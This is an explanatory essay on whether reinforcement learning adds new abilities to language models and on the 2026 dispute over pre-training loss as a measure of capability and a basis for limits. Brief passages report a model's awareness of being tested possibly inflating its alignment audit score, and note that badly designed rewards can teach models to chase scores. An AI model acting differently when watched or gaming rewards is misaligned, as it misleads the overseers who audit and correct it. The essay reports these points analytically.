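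*Steepest Paths First* (2026) also found guessing. With its thinking mode switched off, a model got 48% of 50 hard problems right at least once, but produced valid reasoning for only 16%. Reinforcement learning raised the share with valid reasoning to 52%. This is weak evidence that training expanded what the model could do, because switching on the original model's thinking mode raised the share to 50%.

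Models can also fail a problem because they reach the token limit before finishing their answer. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models with their starting versions, all of which already reasoned at length. He divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. When the limit was about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. On one group of problems, the starting models scored 44% with 4,000 tokens and the trained models scored 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%.

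Where the starting models had enough room to improve, the trained ones were right more often, but they rarely solved problems that the starting models could not. The third part added at most 2.1 points on any test set. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang resampled the answers or read them.

### When the starting model does not catch up

ProRL (2025) is the main evidence that training on checkable rewards can add abilities the starting model lacked. It trained a model for much longer than usual and on several kinds of task. According to the summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the trained model could solve some problems that the starting model had failed even with extensive sampling. The gains were reportedly largest where the starting model was weak. Yang's 20 models include a later version, ProRL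 v2, whose whole gain on physics came from finishing in time. This weakens the case for new abilities but doesn't settle it, because eight attempts at physics problems are a poor test of a claim about very rare successes on other tasks.

A clearer case comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), in which a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write formal specifications of what programs should do. After reinforcement learning, it solved 96.3% of the problems within 256 attempts at each, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. It also solved a larger share of the problems within 8 attempts than the starting model did within 256.

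Some of the best evidence on how this could happen comes from tasks that combine simpler skills. Suppose a problem needs two steps, and a model gets each right 1% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem 81% of the time, even though practice only made it more reliable at steps it could already sometimes do.

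In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed every training puzzle that required the pattern A/B + C or longer patterns related to it. The trained model still learned to use the pattern. The base model could also write it, but hardly ever did on the puzzles that required it, even with 512 times the training budget.

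*Select and Improve* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on tasks where models had to chain three to five skills they already knew separately. The training worked well if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two skills, but brought no improvement if the fine-tuning data contained no chains. This conflicts with an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it had only learned separately.

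### The dispute in late 2026

Recent work mostly finds both effects, in different proportions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after training. The original model could also solve all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts. Longer training modestly improved reasoning, but better formatting produced a much larger gain. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three.

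Shen and colleagues found that on easy chess puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. Pass@16, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, hardly changed in the larger models. A move with a 4% chance turns up within 16 attempts about half the time, so by Yue's standard the model could already find many of the correct moves that training promoted.

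*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that the general question has no answer, and that one should ask what a particular model can already do on a particular task. This includes whether the model can perform the individual steps and whether it ever combines them into a complete solution. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning helped only models that sometimes reached a complete solution, and being able to perform the steps was not enough. When the researchers taught a model to combine the steps, it began to produce complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

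This fits most of the results, including the parity task, where the model had learned the long method before it received any reward. For the maths problems that started the argument, the evidence favours Yue's view that most of the gain is in reliability. But reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do in practice when it has enough partial success to build on.

Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, points out that developers now train models on worked reasoning well before reinforcement learning, and doubts that a true base model with little reasoning ability still exists. This is making it harder to isolate what reinforcement learning adds, because an ability credited to pre-training may come from text that an earlier reinforcement-trained model wrote.

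### Why a lower loss can be a worse start

If later training depends on occasional success, a base model should give good answers enough probability to turn up. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this precise. Let π<sub>D</sub> be the distribution that produced the training data and π̂ the model. For N attempts, they define

$$\text{Cov}_N = P_{y\sim\pi_D}\!\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

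This is the share of answers in the data to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability. A lower share is better, because the model will probably miss those answers in N attempts.

The loss depends on the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, and an average can hide the cases that matter. Take two invented models and a data set in which each question has one answer, always the right one:

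| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right answer | 1/8 on every question | certain on 90% of questions, 1 in 2²⁰ on the rest |
| Average penalty per answer | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| Pass@1 | 12.5% | 90% |
| Pass@64 | 99.98% | 90% |
| Cov₆₄ | 0 | 10% |

Model B has the lower loss and the better first answers, but it would almost never get a reward on a tenth of the questions. Model A would soon produce a rewarded answer to learn from on every question.

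Chen and colleagues saw something similar in a graph-reasoning task. During training, the model kept getting closer to the data distribution, but its coverage sometimes got worse. They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for a method that draws N answers and keeps the best to succeed. For reinforcement learning, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

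The paper's main theorem is more favourable to prediction. It shows that next-token training still improves coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the loss. Suppose an answer occurs 0.1% of the time but does not appear in the training data. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives it zero probability. The model's expected loss is then infinite, even though it leaves only 0.1% of answers uncovered.

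Errors in the loss add up over a long answer, but in the graph task coverage did not get worse as answers became longer. A model that is off by 0.01 per token (in natural logarithms) is off by 10 over 1,000 tokens. A simple bound based on that total suggests that getting within 10% of the best result could take around e¹⁰⁰ attempts, but the graph result shows that this bound is far too pessimistic.

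Pre-training loss can be a good guide to performance after reinforcement learning. In the chess study, ranking the models by pre-training loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them after reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Those models all learned from the same kind of games with the same objective, so two models with similar losses were less likely to have very different coverage.

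### A fraction of a bit per attempt

Yann LeCun has long argued that reward provides little information. At a 2016 conference, according to Analytics India Magazine, he compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of it, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. Unsupervised learning here includes predicting one part of the data from another, as language models do. In his slides, LeCun (2022) estimated that reinforcement learning provides "a few bits for some samples", supervised learning 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and predicting video millions. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he said that a learner without a model of the world would have to drive off a cliff thousands of times before learning that this was a bad idea.

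The arithmetic is on his side. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, learning whether one attempt passed gives

$$0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1} + 0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

The attempt may have taken 10,000 tokens to write. In pre-training, the model would learn from predicting each of those tokens. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay by Toby Ord, puts the maximum information at about 16 bits per token, or 11 once a model has learned how common each token is. Most tokens give a trained model much less than that. But even at 2 bits each, 10,000 tokens of text supply 20,000 bits, over 40,000 times as much as the reward.

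Lambert estimates that developers now use more computing power, on balance, for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Pre-training one model, Beam, took just under four weeks on 6,144 chips, and its reinforcement learning took four weeks on about 10,500.

### Why so little information goes so far

Three researchers tried to explain this in a September 2026 podcast, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). As 张 reports it, Beren Millidge's explanation, apart from the head start that mid-training gives, was that written solutions are a noisier training signal than rewards. A model that learns from a written solution has to match every token, including wording that has nothing to do with why the solution works. The reward carries hardly any information, but all of it is about whether the answer was right.

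This is a good answer to LeCun's count, which treats all bits as equally useful. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalled that some people there once made the opposite mistake about pre-training. They thought minimising the loss would never lead to intelligence, because the important parts were such a small share of it that noise would drown them out. The detective's single-word answer shows why the worry was reasonable, but next-token prediction worked. Schulman thinks the field depends on kinds of generalisation that nobody had reason to expect, such as training on tasks with checkable answers also helping on tasks that are harder to check.

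Charlie O'Neill's explanation was that a model's pass rate on a single task can jump suddenly, perhaps from 0.5% to 90%, but averaging over many tasks makes the overall curve look smooth. These jumps may happen partly because a reward carries more information as the success rate rises towards one half, so a model that starts to succeed can learn more from each attempt.

Another possible reason is that reinforcement learning teaches a model to recover from its own mistakes. In *The Paradigm*, jbetker (2025) argues that pre-training data contains few examples of how to recover from the particular mistakes a model makes. A model trained on its own answers makes those mistakes constantly and is rewarded when it recovers. R1-Zero wrote "wait" more often as training went on, which fits this explanation, although Yue and colleagues also found base models reconsidering their steps in some correct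 answers.

### What gets lost

Schulman also described a drawback, which is that models trained by reinforcement learning keep reusing the same themes and character names in their stories. Many open models also learn from Claude's outputs. He thinks this makes them all write like Claude, and the spreading monoculture worries him.

The falling pass@k curves measure the same problem. In one of Yue's comparisons, training increased the number of problems a model nearly always solved, but also the number it never solved. Sampling from the trained model more randomly, to match the base model's variety, improved its pass@k slightly but left it below the base model's, so reduced randomness doesn't fully explain the loss. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered pass@128. Methods that give rare successes more weight, such as MaxRL, seem more promising.

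### Is it still a predictor?

McGoldrick compares two chess programs, one that predicts a grandmaster's move and one that picks the move with the best chance of winning. He accepts that a base model behaves like the first. After reinforcement learning, he argues, a language model resembles a predictor only in the form of its output. It still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities no longer need to match how often anyone would write each token.

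*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) measured this change directly. In its task, a model has a key that usually works and a hammer as a fallback, and must decide when repeated failures justify switching to the hammer. The base models reproduced the hedging in their training text. With enough examples, their probabilities were on average within two percentage points of the ideal.

Reinforcement learning made the model favour the better action more strongly where the base model had hedged. After a normally reliable key failed once, the base model had a 22% chance of choosing the hammer, and the trained model had a 10% chance, because one failure was not yet a good enough reason to switch. On new problems, training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible policy. The gain came from acting better on the model's existing estimates of what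 was probably true, rather than from improving those estimates.

This looks like the second chess program, though it still depends on the first. When the training text rarely showed the switch, the base model rarely tried the hammer, and reinforcement learning kept rewarding the key. Training then cut the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, even where the hammer was the right choice. Conditioning the base model on success would have made the hammer more likely in those cases. Whether the model started to improve could also depend on how many answers it sampled per problem. Knowing the base model's predictions and the reward is therefore not enough to predict how the trained model will behave, which counts against the explanatory version of the unification claim.

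However, training a model to predict text does have lasting effects on its behaviour. McCoy and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that we should be able to guess a language model's weaknesses from the task it was trained on. They predicted that the probability of the correct output would affect accuracy even when a task has exactly one right answer. Models were indeed better at reversing a list of words when the result was a likely sequence.

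*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The tasks included decoding simple ciphers and converting words to Pig Latin. o1 still did substantially better when the right output was probable, and it used more tokens when the output was improbable. The rarity of the task mattered less than it had for earlier models. o1 is two years old, and newer models may make too few mistakes on such short tasks for the effect to show in their accuracy. But in o1 at least, knowing that the model had first learned to predict text was enough to guess which of two equally simple problems would be harder for it, even after reinforcement learning had trained it to get the answer right.

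## Perplexity as a measure of intelligence

Most research on what prediction contributes has used small or openly released models, because the leading companies rarely publish how well their models predict text. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its pre-training losses, and Anthropic followed twelve days later. The two companies disagree about how informative these losses are.

### The argument for one number

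In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that most of the seemingly separate techniques in modern AI are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from the single, simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. He therefore thinks that anyone who wants to understand how AI is advancing should track how fast the predictors improve.

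Pachocki argues that reinforcement learning mostly draws on what a model has already learned from prediction, not that it is itself a kind of prediction. Yue's pass@k curves suggested roughly the same about maths problems. In Raschka's similar account, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), pre-training gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets the model use it.

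OpenAI measured the loss of the base models behind 13 of its systems on a fixed set of its own source code, held out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Faisal's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (2026) reports that Pachocki links losses below 0.8 to the first transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

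机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, gives Pachocki's reasons for preferring this measure to benchmarks. It sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and models don't max it out the way they max out a test. Developers might also be able to use it to anticipate abilities nobody has tested for yet, and they can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

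### How much a small drop can hide

With natural logarithms, a fall in loss per token from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers the perplexity from 2.69 to 2.14. This modest-looking difference adds up over a long text. Over 1,000 tokens of code, the better model's total loss is 230 nats lower, or about 330 bits, so it gives the code as a whole a probability about 10¹⁰⁰ times higher.

The improvement may also be very uneven. Much of any program is easy to predict, such as closing brackets and variable names that have already appeared. If the whole improvement came from 5% of the tokens, the loss on each of those would have fallen by 4.6 on average, which makes the right token about 100 times more probable. A model could go from almost never writing the crucial line of a program to usually writing it while its average loss fell by less than a quarter of a unit.

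This makes it plausible that new abilities arrive with small changes in loss, but nobody can tell from the loss alone which ones will arrive. Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the models had shown them. He did make a prediction for the drop from 0.70 to 0.68, but it is vague.

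Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data, and that Toby Ord suspects the sharp bend in the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki accepts that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working, does not lower perplexity. So perplexity largely fails to measure a model's ability to reason its way to an answer.

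### Earlier evidence from compression

Pachocki treats "compressor" and "predictor" as the same thing, and researchers had already used compression to study how far language models' abilities extend. In the 2023 tests by Delétang and colleagues, Chinchilla compressed recorded speech even more than photographs, to 16.4% of its original size, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

These figures again leave out the model's size. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and each test set was about one gigabyte, so counting the parameters would make the compressed files around 140 times larger than the originals. Chinchilla is therefore impractical for compressing such files, but its size matters less if the aim is to find out what a model can predict after training.

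A more serious doubt is whether the result is evidence of intelligence. A predictor can save many bits on a photograph just because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and on speech because sound waves are smooth. Chinchilla picked up such regularities from the data in its context, without further training. This supports the idea that learning to predict text produces something more general than knowledge of text, but it doesn't show that Chinchilla could recognise what was in the pictures.

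Huang and colleagues tested the link to intelligence more directly in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). They measured how many bits per character about 30 base models from different organisations needed to encode text. They compared this with the models' average scores on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning, matching the type of text to each area. The relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95.

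Huang and colleagues deliberately left out models with further training, so their results don't show that the line holds for every language model. If it did hold for all of them, Pachocki's case would be very strong.

### Equal losses and unequal scores

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Jared Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. As 机器之心 reports, Kaplan also thinks loss reflects capability far better than the computing power used in training does. But he disputes Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and not cross a limit until they can monitor their models well enough.

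His main evidence compares losses with scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the index places models and benchmarks on one scale using item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different exams. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high score even if nobody has run it on the easy ones.

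Here are OpenAI's losses alongside the capability scores that Anthropic calculated:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost exactly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points more. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's scale, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5.

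Pre-training changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, so Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. His one exception is GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

### What GPT-4o and o1 show

The figure of 0.904 is for a base model before any reinforcement learning, not for the finished o1, so the equal losses don't mean that reinforcement learning left o1's predictions unchanged. It could have raised or lowered o1's loss on source code. In Song's puzzle experiment, the staged model that ended up best at puzzles had become very poor at predicting ordinary text.

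The simplest explanation for the match is that OpenAI built both models on the same base or very similar ones. If so, the 15.5 points come from what happened after pre-training. Not all of that is reinforcement learning in the narrow sense, since o1 also writes out long reasoning before it answers, while GPT-4o answers almost immediately. GPT-4o also had a good deal of later training, including on human preferences.

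The pair refutes the idea that a base model's loss determines how capable the finished system will be. All of this is still consistent with Pachocki's word "harnessing". If reinforcement learning draws out what a predictor already contains, two developers, or one developer on two occasions, could draw out different amounts from the same predictor.

The figures for GPT-4o and o1 count against the explanatory version of the unification claim, because someone who knew only how well the base model predicted code could not have told the model that scores 127 from the one that scores 142.5. They don't count against the mathematical link between the two kinds of training, or against using one loss for both. OpenAI could have trained o1 with Song's single likelihood loss from beginning to end, and its base model would still have measured 0.904, because the measurement came before the model started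 learning from its own answers. The figures also don't show whether GPT-4o and o1 represent the world in the same way.

GPT-4.5 is better evidence for Pachocki's view. OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length, yet it beat GPT-4o by 10 points with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, matching o1's gain through pre-training alone would have required a further fall of about 0.015, or 0.043 in all. That is two years of progress at the pace of 2022 to 2025, or a little over three months at the pace since February 2026. This rate is very rough because it comes from only two models, but it may help explain why reinforcement learning looked like the better investment in 2024, and why pre-training may look attractive again.

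A proper test of the harnessing idea would apply identical reinforcement learning to several base models with different losses. Shen and colleagues did this with small models and chess, and the base models' losses predicted the final ranking well. The nearest published comparison of frontier models measures behaviour instead of ability. Anthropic put four models, from Claude Haiku 5.5 up to Fable 5.2, through later training in the same batch, then audited them automatically for misaligned behaviour. The average score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the weakest base model to 2.67 for the strongest.

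Kaplan takes this as preliminary evidence that stronger base models generalise better from alignment training. He admits that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could have inflated its score. Kaplan and Pachocki both think that how well a model predicts affects how well later training works.

### Why the straight line breaks

Suppose that capability depends on the pre-training loss L and on a second quantity R, the improvement from everything that comes afterwards:

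$$C \approx a - bL + R$$

Huang's base models all had an R of zero and differed little except in how well they predicted, so loss could account for nearly all the variation in their scores. Among GPT-4o, o1 and o3, by contrast, L hardly varies and almost all of the difference in scores comes from R. With GPT-4.5 added, the correlation between loss and score is only 0.08. Kaplan chose these examples to make his point, so a correlation this low is possible but not necessarily typical.

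In 2026 the line seems to come back. These are Anthropic's losses and scores, including three models that it has not released:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
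| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The correlation here is −0.95, as strong as Huang's, even though these are finished models that have had a great deal of reinforcement learning. The correlation doesn't show that lower losses produced the higher scores. Anthropic was presumably improving both stages of training throughout the year, and when L and R improve together, the correlation with loss includes the effects of both. The August model may be a sign of this, since it had a lower loss than Opus 5.5, released a month later, but also a lower score.

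Improvements in loss and capability have also accelerated at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading labs turned to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was hardly changing at the time. In 2026 the loss began to fall several times faster, but according to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index.

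The formula is too simple because R probably depends on L. A better predictor will often produce correct answers on more problems, which gives reinforcement learning more to reward. Pachocki could then be right that most of the capability comes from prediction, even in a period when all the visible gains came from later training. On that view, OpenAI spent 2024 and 2025 making use of a predictor it had finished years earlier. The published figures can't settle this, since they don't show how GPT-3.5 would have performed with o1's training.

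Part of the mismatch also comes from how the two tests work. In a perplexity test, the model has to predict each token immediately. On a benchmark, it can usually write thousands of tokens before answering, and it learns to use them largely through reinforcement learning. Reasoning can also improve prediction, as Reinforcement Pre-Training and RLP found, but only after special training and with a lot of compute. Pachocki's remark that reasoning doesn't lower perplexity is therefore a fair description of ordinary models.

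According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that as a model's loss falls, it can do more tasks without writing out its reasoning. In terms of Sutskever's detective story, a better predictor should be able to name the culprit in more stories without writing out its reasoning first.

### Whose text, and whose tokens

OpenAI's latest unreleased model has a loss of 0.732 and Anthropic's has 0.225, but the lower loss does not mean that Anthropic's model is the better predictor. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units.

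The choice of text makes a very large difference. Greene ran three models from one family on news articles, a papal encyclical and James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. In bits per byte:

| Parameters | News from 2026 | Encyclical | *Finnegans Wake* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.11 |
| 4 billion | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.96 |
| 14 billion | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.87 |

The models rank in the same order on every text, which is encouraging for comparing one company's models by loss. But the largest model's figure on *Finnegans Wake* is far worse than the smallest model's on news. Going from the smallest model to the largest cuts the figure by 25% on news but only 11% on *Finnegans Wake*, so the shape of the curve also depends partly on the text being predicted.

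This matters for OpenAI's curve because all of its test data is source code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mixture as one of the things developers adjust to improve pre-training. If OpenAI increased that share in 2026, its models would have improved faster at predicting code than at predicting anything else. Nothing published so far shows how much of the acceleration would appear on novels or medical records.

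Another difficulty is that loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. If a model has an average loss of 0.90 over 1,000 tokens, its total loss is 900. A new tokenizer with longer tokens might split the same text into 900 tokens. A model that predicts the text equally well would then have a loss of 1.00 per token and seem worse. Greene avoids this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

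OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If they don't, the fall from 0.91 to 0.904 understates how much GPT-4o's base model improved on GPT-4, and pre-training contributed more in those years than he concludes. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 would still hold, because both came after the change.

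### How to look worse at prediction

Pachocki's limits would apply to models whose loss is too low, so a company could stay within them by making its loss look higher. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks this could happen in several ways, even without any intention to cheat. Developers could change how the learning rate (the size of each training update) falls towards the end of pre-training, add a second objective alongside next-token prediction, or switch to text diffusion, which does not train on the ordinary cross-entropy. They could also test the model on data left in a format that differs from its training data.

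None of these has to weaken the model that customers eventually get. Customers don't buy a model for its pre-training loss, so a company would lose very little by letting the loss get worse. Lowering a score on the capability index is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor could more easily catch the lie. Kaplan would therefore keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model, including how much it speeds up AI research.

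This is a good objection to using loss as a limit, but a weaker one to Pachocki's view of where intelligence comes from. A student who deliberately fails a test hasn't shown that the test is a bad measure of students who try. As long as a developer is honestly minimising its predictors' loss on a fixed and varied set of texts, the loss can still show whether they are getting better.

Kaplan still worries that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards smaller base models with very heavy reinforcement learning. He considers this more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Companies might also slip ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where it would not count towards the limit. Song and colleagues' mixed training already works this way, and it lowered the loss on held-out text. If a company trained on such a mixture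 from the start, pre-training would have no obvious end at which to take the measurement.
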